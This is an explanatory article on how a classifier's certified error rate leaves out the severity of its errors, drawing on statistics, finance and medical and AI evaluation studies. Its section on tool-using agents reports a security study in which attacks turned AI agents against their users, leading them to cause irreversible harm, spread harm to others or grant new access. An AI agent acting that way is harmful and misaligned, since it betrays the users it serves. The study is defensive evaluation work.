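# Error Rate and Harm: What a Bound on How Often a Classifier Errs Leaves Out

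## What does a bound on a classifier's error rate promise?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into junk and legitimate mail, and a screening program sorts X-rays by whether they show a fracture. In machine learning, a computer fits the rule to examples with known answers, and the resulting rule is often accurate but almost never perfect. Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule's performance on a finite set of examples predicts its performance on new cases. One of the field's main results is the error-rate bound, a statement, at a given level of confidence, that the classifier is wrong on at most some share of new cases.

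A bound on a classifier's error rate is attractive as evidence of safety because people can prove it without understanding how the classifier works internally. The bound limits how often the classifier errs, but the same error rate can go with very different amounts of damage.

### Counting errors

Langford's (2005) *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* sets out the usual model, in which cases are drawn independently from some distribution and each case pairs an input with its correct answer. In his weather example, the input is barometric pressure and cloud cover, and the answer is whether it rains that day. A classifier's error rate is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a new case from that distribution. We can't observe this rate directly because we don't know the distribution, but we can count errors in a sample. Suppose a classifier predicts "no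 rain" every day and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. Langford's exact calculation then places its error rate between 30% and 47%, at 90% confidence.

Counting errors amounts to using a loss function, a rule that gives each answer a number, higher for worse answers. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, whatever the consequences. Its average over a test is the share of wrong answers, and its average over the whole distribution is the error rate. The statistics are easy because each test case is like a flip of a biased coin, so the number of errors in a run of tests follows the binomial distribution, which statisticians can compute exactly. For this reason, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), a paper on guarantees for many kinds of loss, has a separate and tighter bound for losses that can only be 0 or 1.

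An error rate counts every error as 1, whether it is a trivial slip or a disaster. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) define safety as minimising both risk and missing knowledge about harms. They complain more broadly that common loss functions measure the abstract distance between a prediction and the truth, not anything like loss of life.

### A certificate from a clean test

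The simplest bound needs only school algebra. Suppose a team trains a classifier, fixes it, and then tries it on n fresh cases, and it gets every one right. Call its unknown error rate e. The chance that it answers one case correctly is 1 − e, and the chance that it answers n independent cases correctly is

(1 − e)^n.

If the error rate e is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 tests is about 37%, so 1,000 clean tests are weak evidence that the error rate is any lower. The chance of seeing no errors in 2,995 tests is just below 5%, and it is lower still for any error rate above 0.1%. So after 2,995 clean tests, either the error rate is at most 0.1% or the team got a result that had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians describe this as an error rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence.

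The same equation, solved for e, gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n clean tests. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials as the numbers needed for bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many tests. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of thumb to surgeons, who may be tempted to conclude from reports of operations without complications that there is no risk. For very small samples it is better to use the exact formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies to early trials of new treatments. If none of twenty patients has an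 adverse event, the bound on the true rate is still about 14%.

A test in which the classifier makes errors can still yield a certificate, but it needs more cases. In Langford's general version, the bound is the largest error rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of a result as good as the observed one. One error in the test raises the number of cases needed for the 0.1% bound from 2,995 to 4,742. He also warns against the textbook shortcut of adding two standard deviations to the observed error rate. When the test has no errors, the standard deviation is zero, so the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, as if the classifier were perfect.

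The 95% describes the test procedure. If 1,000 teams each tested a classifier with an error rate above 1 in 1,000, at most about 50 would see 2,995 answers without an error and wrongly certify their classifier. The probability that a particular certified classifier is good need not be 95%, because it depends on which classifiers people test. If they tested only bad ones, every certificate would be false.

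The test cases must also resemble the cases the classifier meets in use. Langford assumes that cases are drawn independently from the distribution, and he calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his model. Even his weather example fits this assumption poorly, since neighbouring days tend to be alike. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, show how test and use can differ with the example of a car that drives on a Californian highway and then in an old Italian city. The car faces two different distributions and may need a different model for each. The team must also settle on its classifier before it sees the test cases, or the cases are no longer fresh.

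Even if all of this holds, a bound of 0.1% on the error rate still allows many errors. A classifier at that limit has about a 63% chance of making at least one error in its first 1,000 decisions, and it will make around 1,000 errors in a million decisions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors cause.

### From errors to harm

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The EU's AI Act defines risk the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*).

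Harm is the damage that results from a decision, measured in whatever unit suits the case, such as money, days in hospital or deaths. Severity is how much harm an error does when it occurs. Expected harm is the average harm per decision.

These quantities fit together in a simple way. Divide all decisions into wrong ones and right ones. The average harm per decision is the error rate times the average harm of a wrong decision, plus the share of right decisions times the average harm of a right one. If right decisions do no harm, the second part vanishes and what remains is

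expected harm = error rate × average severity of an error.

This identity follows from how averages work, without any theory of accidents. It does require that right answers be harmless, which may not be true. Srivastava separately considers harm from systems that behave exactly as intended. For example, an accurate tenant-screening program may still leave a family without a home.

Some writers split severity into several factors. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure causes harm, times the severity of that harm. Their formula agrees with the shorter identity if errors caught in time count as having zero severity. For example, if a clerk intercepts nine errors out of ten and the tenth costs 100, the average severity is 10. *Agentic AI Systems and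 Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts its formula from credit risk, where a bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would lose. The paper's factors are the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and the "blast radius", or how far the damage spreads.

The identity is about averages, and it is easy to misuse on a single event. Srivastava and Sah illustrate their version with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after it deployed faulty software. They set the realised loss equal to the expected loss, assume a 90% chance that a failure gets through and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and solve for a failure probability of about 98% per deployment. But the loss from one failed deployment is not an average that includes deployments that might have gone well, and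 one incident is not enough to estimate how likely it was. This mistake does not affect their wider argument that existing frameworks for AI risk concentrate on making failures rarer and largely neglect what happens after a failure.

A bound on a classifier's error rate limits how often it errs but not how severe its errors are on average. Kaindl and Kramer propose using such bounds in the safety analysis of cars and trains, so that a bound on a classifier's errors becomes part of a bound on the probability of a hazard. They note that risk involves severity as well as probability, and they look forward to a time when the safety risks of machine-learned systems will be "precisely known". But their method supplies only the probability, so the severity has to come from elsewhere in the analysis.

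*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) is more careful on this point. It examines how many questions about medical images a program can take on while a certified limit on its error rate holds. Its main results count all errors equally, so mistaking the type of scan weighs as much as a mistake about an abnormality. An appendix tries unequal weights, with errors in the most harmful of three tiers counting nine times as much as those in the least harmful. With these weights and an error limit of 20%, the share of questions a program could take on roughly halved on one set of images and rose slightly on another. These results are not certified, because the harm tiers were rough (a language model drafted them and the researchers reviewed them) and the calculation picked the best threshold in hindsight. According to the appendix, certifying a harm-weighted risk would require a different bound.

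### Detectors A and B

In an invented example, detectors A and B are yes-or-no classifiers, each certified to err at most once in 1,000 decisions. Each errs at exactly that rate, so over a million decisions each makes 1,000 errors, and its correct answers do no harm.

Every one of A's errors costs 10 units of harm. Of B's errors, 999 cost 10 units each, and one costs 10 million.

| Over one million decisions | Detector A | Detector B |
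|---|---|---|
| Certified limit on the error rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total harm | 10,000 | 10,009,990 |
| Average severity of an error | 10 | 10,009.99 |
| Expected harm per decision | 0.01 | about 10.01 |

Each detector has a total 0-1 loss of 1,000 over the million decisions, an average of 0.001. Comparing their certificates would therefore give no reason to prefer one to the other, even though B does about a thousand times as much harm.

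Detectors that err exactly as often as their certificates allow are an extreme case, since a certificate sets only an upper limit and a classifier may err far less often. But if both detectors erred half as often, with the same mix of minor and serious errors, each would do half as much harm. B would still do about a thousand times as much harm as A, because the ratio between them comes entirely from the severity of their errors.

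B's typical error also causes 10 units of harm, the same as A's. A reviewer reading B's errors in random order would most likely go through hundreds of ordinary ones before reaching the exception. That one error accounts for 99.9% of B's harm. Without it, B's total would be 9,990, ten units less than A's.

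## Can the amount of harm be worked out from the error rate?

The error rate alone doesn't determine how much harm a classifier does, and a classifier with a lower error rate can do more harm than one with a higher rate. Suppose a third detector, C, errs on two decisions in every 1,000, twice as often as B, and each error does 10 units of harm. Over a million decisions, C makes 2,000 errors and does 20,000 units of harm, or 0.02 per decision, compared with about 10.01 per decision for B. A buyer who compared only their error rates would choose B, which does about 500 times as much harm as C.

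C's error rate is twice B's, but B's errors are on average about 1,000 times as severe. To work out the amount of harm from an error rate, we also need to know something about the severity of the errors.

### A ceiling on harm

Suppose we know the largest harm that a single decision can do, the harm ceiling. No error costs more than the ceiling, so the average error can't either, and

expected harm ≤ error rate × harm ceiling.

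The bound on expected harm holds however the errors are divided between minor and serious ones, provided that right answers do no harm. It has the same confidence level as the certificate, so if a test shows at 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1%, the bound on expected harm also holds at 95% confidence.

The bound can be very loose. If detector B's worst error, at 10 million units, is also the worst possible, the bound is 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 units per decision, while B's true expected harm is 10.01. The bound is about 1,000 times too high because it counts each of B's 1,000 errors as the worst one. Detector A, which does the same job and has the same worst possible error, also gets a bound of 10,000, a million times its true expected harm of 0.01. C gets 20,000, so the bound still ranks it behind B.

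More testing would not bring the harm bound down to B's true expected harm. B errs once in 1,000 decisions, so no valid test could push its certified error rate below 0.1% or its harm bound below 10,000. For the bound to match the true expected harm, the certified rate would have to be about one in a million.

A floor on the harm per error helps a little. If every error does at least 10 units of harm, an error rate of exactly 0.1% implies an expected harm of at least 0.01 units per decision. Together, the floor and the ceiling place the expected harm between 0.01 and 10,000 units, a range of a million to one, which is the ratio of the ceiling to the floor. When that ratio is small, we can learn most of what we want to know from the error rate. For example, if a machine sorts parts and every mistake wastes between one and two units of money, its error rate fixes the expected loss to within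 a factor of two.

For serious accidents, the ceiling on harm may be too high to be useful. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, notes that the number of victims of a catastrophe has an upper limit but treats such quantities as if they had none.

### Probabilities and payoffs

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, argues that researchers on decision-making often confuse the probability of an event with the gain or loss it brings. He gives the example of a trader who thinks the market will probably go up but bets on a fall. The trader thinks a fall is unlikely but could be very large, so the bet has a positive expected return.

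The argument has a precise form. Let x be the size of a loss, f(x) its probability density, K some threshold, and p(K) the probability that the loss exceeds K. In the simplest case, where the impact of a loss is just its size, the two quantities that Taleb says people confuse are

I₁ = ∫ x f(x) dx, taken over all x above K, and

I₂ = K × p(K).

I₁ includes each loss beyond the threshold at its full size, whereas I₂ replaces each one with K. The two are equal only if the impact stays constant above the threshold. A 0-1 loss meets this condition because every error scores 1, but the size of a harm usually varies above the threshold.

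Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give a formula for the difference:

I₁ = K × p(K) + ∫ p(x) dx, again over all x above K.

Suppose the threshold K is 1,000 and a loss is 1,500. The first term accounts for 1,000 of that loss. The second contributes the other 500, because the loss also exceeds every level between 1,000 and 1,500. The probability of exceeding K gives us only the first term.

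How much the second term matters depends on how quickly large losses become rare. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, they become rare so fast that losses beyond a high threshold are nearly all close to it. Taleb proves that the ratio I₁/I₂ then tends to 1 as K grows. In his table for the normal distribution, the ratio is 1.36 at a threshold that one case in ten exceeds, and 1.06 at a threshold that one in 10,000 exceeds.

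In a power-law distribution, the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−a) for large x, where a is the tail index. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^a, however large x already is. When a is greater than 1, the second term works out at K × p(K)/(a − 1), so the ratio is

I₁/I₂ = a/(a − 1).

This ratio doesn't shrink as the threshold rises. Suppose two systems each cause a loss above 1,000 units once in every 1,000 decisions, and that losses above 1,000 follow a power law in both. If the index is 3 in the first system, its average loss beyond 1,000 is 1,500. If the index is 1.15 in the second, its average is about 7,667. These losses therefore add 1.5 units per decision in the first system and about 7.67 in the second, but an auditor who counted losses above 1,000 would find no difference between the systems. An index of 1.15 is plausible, since Taleb puts the index for the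 80/20 pattern of wealth at 1.16. As the index falls towards 1, the ratio grows without limit.

The probability and the payoff can also move in opposite directions. Taleb takes a lognormal distribution, which is skewed with a long right tail, and increases its spread while holding its mean fixed. With a mean of 100 and a spread parameter of 1, his formulas give a 31% chance of a loss above 100, and those losses contribute 69 units to the average. With a spread parameter of 4, the chance falls to 2.3% and the contribution rises to 98. Someone who tracked only the number of losses above 100 would see a thirteenfold improvement, even though those losses now contribute more to the average.

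The gap between error rate and harm widens when harm grows faster than the thing being measured. In another of Taleb's examples, an investor earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price move, and forecasts that the average move will be below 1. In one week the moves are five 1s and two 0s, and in another they are six 0s and one 5. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the forecast is right both times, but the investor gains 2 in the first week and loses 18 in the second.

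Taleb also criticises some models that use the credit-risk version of the identity for expected harm. They calculate the share of a loan that would be lost from the collateral's overall expected value, when they should use its expected value given that the borrower has defaulted. Taleb says that in 2007, after a wave of foreclosures, most collateral fell to about a third of its expected value. For a loan of 100 with a 1% chance of default and collateral expected to fetch 90, the expected loss seems to be 0.1, but it is 0.7 if the collateral fetches 30 after a default. Severity in the identity likewise means the severity of the errors that actually happen, so an estimate based on typical cases will be too low if a classifier tends to fail where most is at stake.

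### The forecasters' reply

Taleb's main target was research on human forecasters, some of whom replied. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a programme to find people with a talent for estimating the probabilities of political events, whom he called superforecasters. Taleb and two co-authors later called the programme a "masquerade" that pretended to assess extreme risks through tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the programme never aimed to assess extreme risks. The American intelligence agencies that sponsored the tournaments wanted better answers to questions that would be settled soon, and the organisers chose events that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, the programme's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups.

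They also argue that the two research programmes complement each other. Society can't prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, so it has to set priorities, partly by judging probabilities. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if his estimate of the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. They concede that their methods for improving probability judgements will probably help less as events become rarer. They also agree that, to predict the size of extreme events, researchers would need to forecast whole distributions and use different scoring rules.

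Taleb and colleagues deny that the programmes are complementary. They say that skill at predicting the probability of exceeding a threshold "provides no information" on the expected loss above it. The two sides also disagree about what Taleb and Tetlock agreed in a joint 2013 paper. Tetlock's side cites it as recognising that the approaches are complementary, while Taleb's side reads it as saying the opposite for fat-tailed quantities.

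Both sides accept that a probability is not an expected loss. But "no information" is too strong, because the probability is a factor in the expected loss. If the mix of minor and serious events stays the same, halving the probability halves the loss. Taleb's lognormal example shows that the mix can change. So a lower error rate means less expected harm unless the remaining errors are enough worse on average to cancel the gain.

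Much of the rest of the dispute is about human judgement and doesn't carry over to classifiers, because an error-rate bound comes from counting errors and doesn't depend on anyone's sense of how likely they are. Taleb argues that psychologists were too quick to conclude that people overestimate small risks, because people asked about floods or botulism may be thinking of severity as well as probability. He also objects to judging forecasters by their calibration, meaning whether events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome.

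The difference between the two integrals still applies, whether the probability comes from a person or a test. Taleb adds that averages of yes-or-no outcomes stabilize quickly even when the underlying quantity has a fat tail, while averages of the quantity itself may need far more data. That helps to explain why certifying an error rate takes comparatively little data.

### More cautious summaries

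The error rate is an average, and an average can be low even when rare errors are disastrous. A measure of the worst cases might work better, and finance has two standard ones.

The quantile at level b is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least b. Bankers call it value at risk. If a portfolio's one-day 99% value at risk is a million dollars, the portfolio loses at most a million on 99 days out of 100. The measure does not show how large the loss is on the remaining day.

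The tail average at level b is the average loss over the worst 1 − b share of cases, so at 99% it covers the worst 1%. Writers in finance and machine learning call it conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. It includes the size of every loss in the tail, so it can reflect a disaster that the quantile misses.

The quantile of a sum of losses can also be larger than the sum of their quantiles. Suppose a system runs two detectors whose errors are independent, and each errs on 0.7% of cases. The 99% quantile of each detector's 0-1 loss is 0, because each is right more than 99% of the time. But at least one of them errs on about 1.4% of cases, so the 99% quantile of their total loss is 1. By contrast, the tail average of a sum is never more than the sum of the tail averages.

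Applying the tail average to the 0-1 loss is easy. Call the error rate e, and line up all the decisions from worst to best, so that the errors come first. If e is at least 1 − b, the errors fill the whole of the worst 1 − b share and the tail average is 1. If e is smaller, all the errors fit inside that share with right answers making up the rest, and the average is e/(1 − b). In one formula,

tail average of the 0-1 loss = min(1, e/(1 − b)).

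At the 99% level this is 100 times the error rate, up to a maximum of 1, so detectors A and B both get 0.1 and C gets 0.2. The more cautious measure ranks the detectors in the same order as the error rate did, because a 0-1 loss can take only two values and how often it equals 1 determines its entire distribution. A and B have the same error rate, so their 0-1 losses have the same distribution, and no summary of that distribution, however cautious, can tell them apart.

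### Criterion collapse

Machine-learning researchers found this while trying to train classifiers that would hold up when conditions change. In one popular method, distributionally robust learning, a classifier is judged by its risk after an adversary has reweighted the cases to make it look as bad as possible. The adversary is restricted by a fixed limit on an f-divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that under the 0-1 loss this worst-case risk ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error rate does, as long as the worst-case risk is below 1. The adversary can raise the risk only by moving weight from right answers to wrong ones, and how far it can raise it depends only on the share of wrong ones. If the worst-case risk reaches 1 for one classifier,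 it is also 1 for every classifier with an equal or higher error rate, so the measure no longer separates them.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, used the formula above to prove the corresponding result for the tail average, that a classifier with the lowest error rate among the available ones also has the lowest tail average. If the lowest error rate is smaller than the share of cases in the tail, a classifier with the lowest tail average also has the lowest error rate. These results require the classifier to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input.

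Choosing at random among several classifiers can lower the chance of error on the worst cases without changing the average. Zhai and colleagues imagine five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at least four right on every case. For each new case, the system picks one of the five at random. No case then has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer. Since the average chance is 10%, half the cases must have a 20% chance and the other half none. The average chance of error over the worst 10% of cases is therefore 20%, whereas for a single classifier with 90% accuracy it would be 100%.

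This improvement depends on scoring each case by its chance of error. The randomised system still gets one case in ten wrong, so if we score the answers it actually gives, the worst tenth are all wrong and the tail average is 1 again. Randomising spreads the risk of error more evenly over the cases, which may matter for fairness, but it doesn't take account of which errors would be seriously harmful.

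Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, calls the general phenomenon "criterion collapse": optimising one measure is enough to optimise another, so choosing between them makes no difference. He shows how far it reaches. Suppose someone replaces the 0-1 loss L by any function f(L) and minimises the average. That average is

f(0) + e × (f(1) − f(0)),

which depends on the classifier only through e. If f(1) is larger than f(0), the best classifier is the one with the lowest error rate. If f(1) is smaller, the best classifier is, absurdly, the one with the highest. Squaring the loss or taking its exponential changes nothing.

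Holland proves similar results for quantiles and for a broad family of measures that includes the tail average. In each case a classifier that minimises the error rate also minimises the cautious measure, but one that minimises the cautious measure may not minimise the error rate. For example, if every available classifier errs on more than 1% of cases, they all have a 99% tail average of 1, so they are all optimal by that measure however much their error rates differ. On a 0-1 loss, then, a cautious measure can miss differences in error rate, and it can't reveal any other differences between classifiers.

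The 0-1 loss is hard to optimise because it jumps suddenly from 0 to 1, so most training uses a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, which also depends on how confident the classifier was. Surrogate losses take many values, so a cautious measure of them doesn't necessarily collapse. Holland shows that it does for binary classification if the model can represent essentially any scoring rule, the surrogate is a convex function of the usual kind, and the measure belongs to a family that strictly increases whenever a loss does. Tilted risk, which weights losses exponentially, meets the last condition, but the tail average doesn't because it ignores changes in losses below its threshold.

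When the choice of models is limited, minimizing the worst surrogate loss can select a different classifier than minimizing the error rate, though not necessarily a less harmful one. Holland constructs a case with only two classifiers, one right on a share p of cases and the other right on the rest. If p is 90%, the first classifier is wrong on 10% of cases but very confident when it is wrong. With one of Holland's settings, its worst logistic loss, a standard surrogate, is about 4.0. The second is wrong on 90% of cases but less confident, and its worst loss is about 2.1. Choosing by worst surrogate loss alone would therefore select the second classifier. Surrogate losses measure confidence in wrong answers, and a confident mistake may do far less harm than a hesitant one.

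Holland also trained neural networks on four sets of images with five criteria, including the tail average and tilted risk, and chose the settings that were most accurate on held-out images. Test accuracy was essentially the same for all five. For tilted risk, the best setting in every trial was zero tilt, which is ordinary training. The experiment was small and limited to image classification, and selecting for accuracy favours settings close to ordinary training. It does show that a cautious criterion may have little effect if people still judge the result by accuracy.

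### Quantiles and tail averages of harm

The tail average becomes useful when we apply it to harm. The worst 1% of a million decisions is 10,000 decisions, more than enough to include every error that A, B or C makes, so each detector's 99% tail average is its total harm divided by 10,000. The 99.99% tail average covers only the worst 100 decisions.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
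| Error rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 99% tail average of the 0-1 loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected harm per decision | 0.01 | about 10.01 | 0.02 |
| 99% quantile of harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% tail average of harm | 1 | about 1,001 | 2 |
| 99.99% quantile of harm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 99.99% tail average of harm | 10 | about 100,010 | 10 |

The quantile separates the three detectors poorly. At 99% it is 0 for all three, since each does no harm on at least 99% of decisions. At 99.99% it is 10 for all three. It reflects B's catastrophic error only at levels above 99.9999%, because that error occurs once in a million decisions. The tail average separates B from the others at every level in the table.

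At 99%, though, the tail average gives no information beyond expected harm. All the harm falls within the worst 1% of decisions, so the tail average is 100 times the expected harm. It begins to add information when the tail is smaller than the share of errors. At 99.99%, A and C both have a tail average of 10, because their worst errors are equally bad even though C makes more of them. A is still better on total harm, but someone who cares only about the worst 100 decisions has no reason to prefer it.

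When harm has a fat tail, a modest error in the probability of exceeding a threshold can also become a very large error in the threshold itself, as Taleb and colleagues point out. For a power law with index a, halving the probability multiplies the matching threshold by 2^(1/a). The threshold rises by 26% for an index of 3 and by 83% for an index of 1.15, and it quadruples for an index of 0.5. Taleb and colleagues put the indices for pandemics and wars below 1.

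Bank regulators have already moved from the quantile to the tail average. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, long based capital requirements for trading losses on value at risk at the 99% level. That measure does not reflect the size of losses beyond the threshold, which the committee came to see as a serious weakness. Its 2016 market risk standard replaced value at risk with expected shortfall at 97.5%.

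If losses follow a normal distribution, replacing 99% value at risk with 97.5% expected shortfall makes almost no difference, because the first is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the second is 2.34. If losses follow a power law with index 3, expected shortfall is about 1.1 times value at risk, and with index 1.15 it is about 3.5 times. So the new rule requires noticeably more capital only where large losses are much larger than the threshold. Banks can calculate expected shortfall because they record their losses in money, but a classifier test that records only right and wrong answers contains no amounts of harm to average.

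## How unequal are the errors of real systems?

Detector B's errors are unequal because we invented them that way. To find out how unequal a real system's errors are, researchers have to grade each error for severity as well as count it, and few do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries written by language models, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. Researchers in this field do count errors, and their published rates of hallucination, meaning text that the source material doesn't support, range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

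### Medical notes and advice

A rate of 1.47% also appears in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which did grade its errors. The researchers had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows, each on 25 consultations, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and marked unsupported sentences in the note as hallucinations and clinically relevant sentences missing from it as omissions. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

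The doctors found 191 hallucinations in 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and marked 84 of them, or 44%, as major. They found 1,712 omissions in 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) and marked 286, or 16.7%, as major.

By these rates, omissions are more than twice as common as hallucinations. Among major errors alone, hallucinations have the higher rate, at 0.65% of note sentences compared with 0.58% of transcript sentences for omissions. But these two rates have different denominators, and a patient is affected by the whole note. The average note had about 0.19 major hallucinations and 0.64 major omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true of a single error, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

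The mix of minor and major errors also changed between some versions of the system, so a severity estimate for one version may be wrong for the next. In one series of experiments, better instructions cut minor omissions from 130 to 54 and major ones from 61 to none. In another comparison, an extra step that first extracted facts from the transcript raised minor hallucinations from 5 to 29 and major ones from 4 to 25, so the major share hardly changed.

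The consultations were mock, so no patient's care depended on the notes, and the grades describe what an error could have done. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose instructions they were improving.

To grade medical advice, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, took 100 cases modelled on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and added ten variants of each, with changes that should not affect the right advice. For every case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions on a nine-point scale. Scores of 9, 8 and 7 mean that omitting the action could do severe, moderate or mild harm, respectively. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 mean that taking it could do severe, moderate or mild harm, and scores of 4 to 6 are for actions that could go either way. A system can therefore err by recommending a bad action or by omitting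 a good one.

The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have done severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. These figures cover only severe errors, so they don't show what share of all errors were severe. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, which fits the totals for the medical notes.

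An imaginary adviser that never recommended anything would have had a severe error in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems. This comparison matters because a patient whose doctor doesn't use the system still faces some risk. Wu and colleagues caution that their rates describe a selected set of cases, not what happens in clinics. Their automated grader was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it.

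### Speech transcripts

Speech recognition provided an early example of a system with a low error rate but a large share of harmful errors. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, using recordings of people with language disorders. According to Healthcare Brew (2024), they divided the audio into 13,140 ten-second segments and checked the transcripts by hand. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper had written something nobody said.

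The researchers judged that 38% of the hallucinations contained explicit harms, such as violent content, invented associations or false claims of authority. That is about 71 segments, or one in 185. They based these judgments on the invented words, not on what happened to anyone who relied on them. The rate may not carry over to other speakers, because hallucinations were more common in recordings with long pauses.

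Whisper is still widely used, and developers train other transcription systems on its output, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Much of the later research has tested it on audio without speech, where any text is an error and nobody has to judge it. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which a version called large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.88% for the same version on their own recordings and cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% by another method.

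These improvements are large, but they are measured by 0-1 loss. Many of the hallucinations on silent or noisy recordings are stray acknowledgements or markers for applause, and we can't tell from the rates whether the harmful share has risen or fallen since 2024, when it was 38%.

### Agents that use tools

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software, for example by sending email or editing files. Developers test agents' security by trying to turn them against their users, and usually report the share of attempts that succeed. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, graded 410 test episodes by the worst thing the agent did. A program assigned the grades by applying fixed rules to the log of the agent's actions.

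The table gives his results for GPT-4o mini, an older, low-cost model, with and without one defence.

| Grade | Worst outcome | No defence (50 episodes) | With the defence (50 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect | 15 | 19 |
| L1 | Harmful action attempted but blocked | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | Reversible harm to the user only | 0 | 0 |
| L3 | Irreversible harm to the user only | 4 | 4 |
| L4 | Harm that reached other people or shared data | 30 | 24 |
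| L5 | New access or powers granted to someone | 0 | 1 |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions, each worse than the last | 1 | 2 |
| | Success rate of attacks, as the benchmark counts it | 48% | 40% |

The defence lowered the success rate of attacks from 48% (24 of 50 episodes) to 40% (20 of 50), while the number of episodes in the two worst grades rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks that got past the defence had become more dangerous. The counts are too small to establish this. If the four episodes in the worst grades were split at random between the two groups of 50, three or more would be in the group with the defence about 31% of the time. The drop in the success rate could easily be chance too.

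The grades and the success rate also give different counts of harmful episodes. Without the defence, 35 of the 50 episodes ended in a harmful action, but the benchmark counted only 24 successes. Owiredu-Ashley's rules count any completed action that serves the attacker's stated goal, whereas the benchmark checks for a particular result. In a separate test of another defence, the reported success rate fell from 40% to 0%, but one of the 55 episodes contained an L4 action that the benchmark missed. Even if none of the 55 attacks had succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate would be about 5%.

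All the harmful actions in the study came from GPT-4o mini. The three other models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed at L0 in every episode. The study therefore provides little evidence about how severe the errors of better-defended models are when they occur.

The grades are also only ranks. The scale doesn't define how much worse L5 is than L4, so we can't average the grades into an expected harm. Even the order is open to dispute. Permanently deleting the only copy of a user's work is graded L3, while making a reversible change to something that colleagues share is graded L4.

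### Driverless cars

The studies above grade the harm that errors could do, while Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes figures on harm that occurred. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities. The company compares their crashes with a human benchmark that it takes from police records and adjusts for the areas where its cars drive.

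| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

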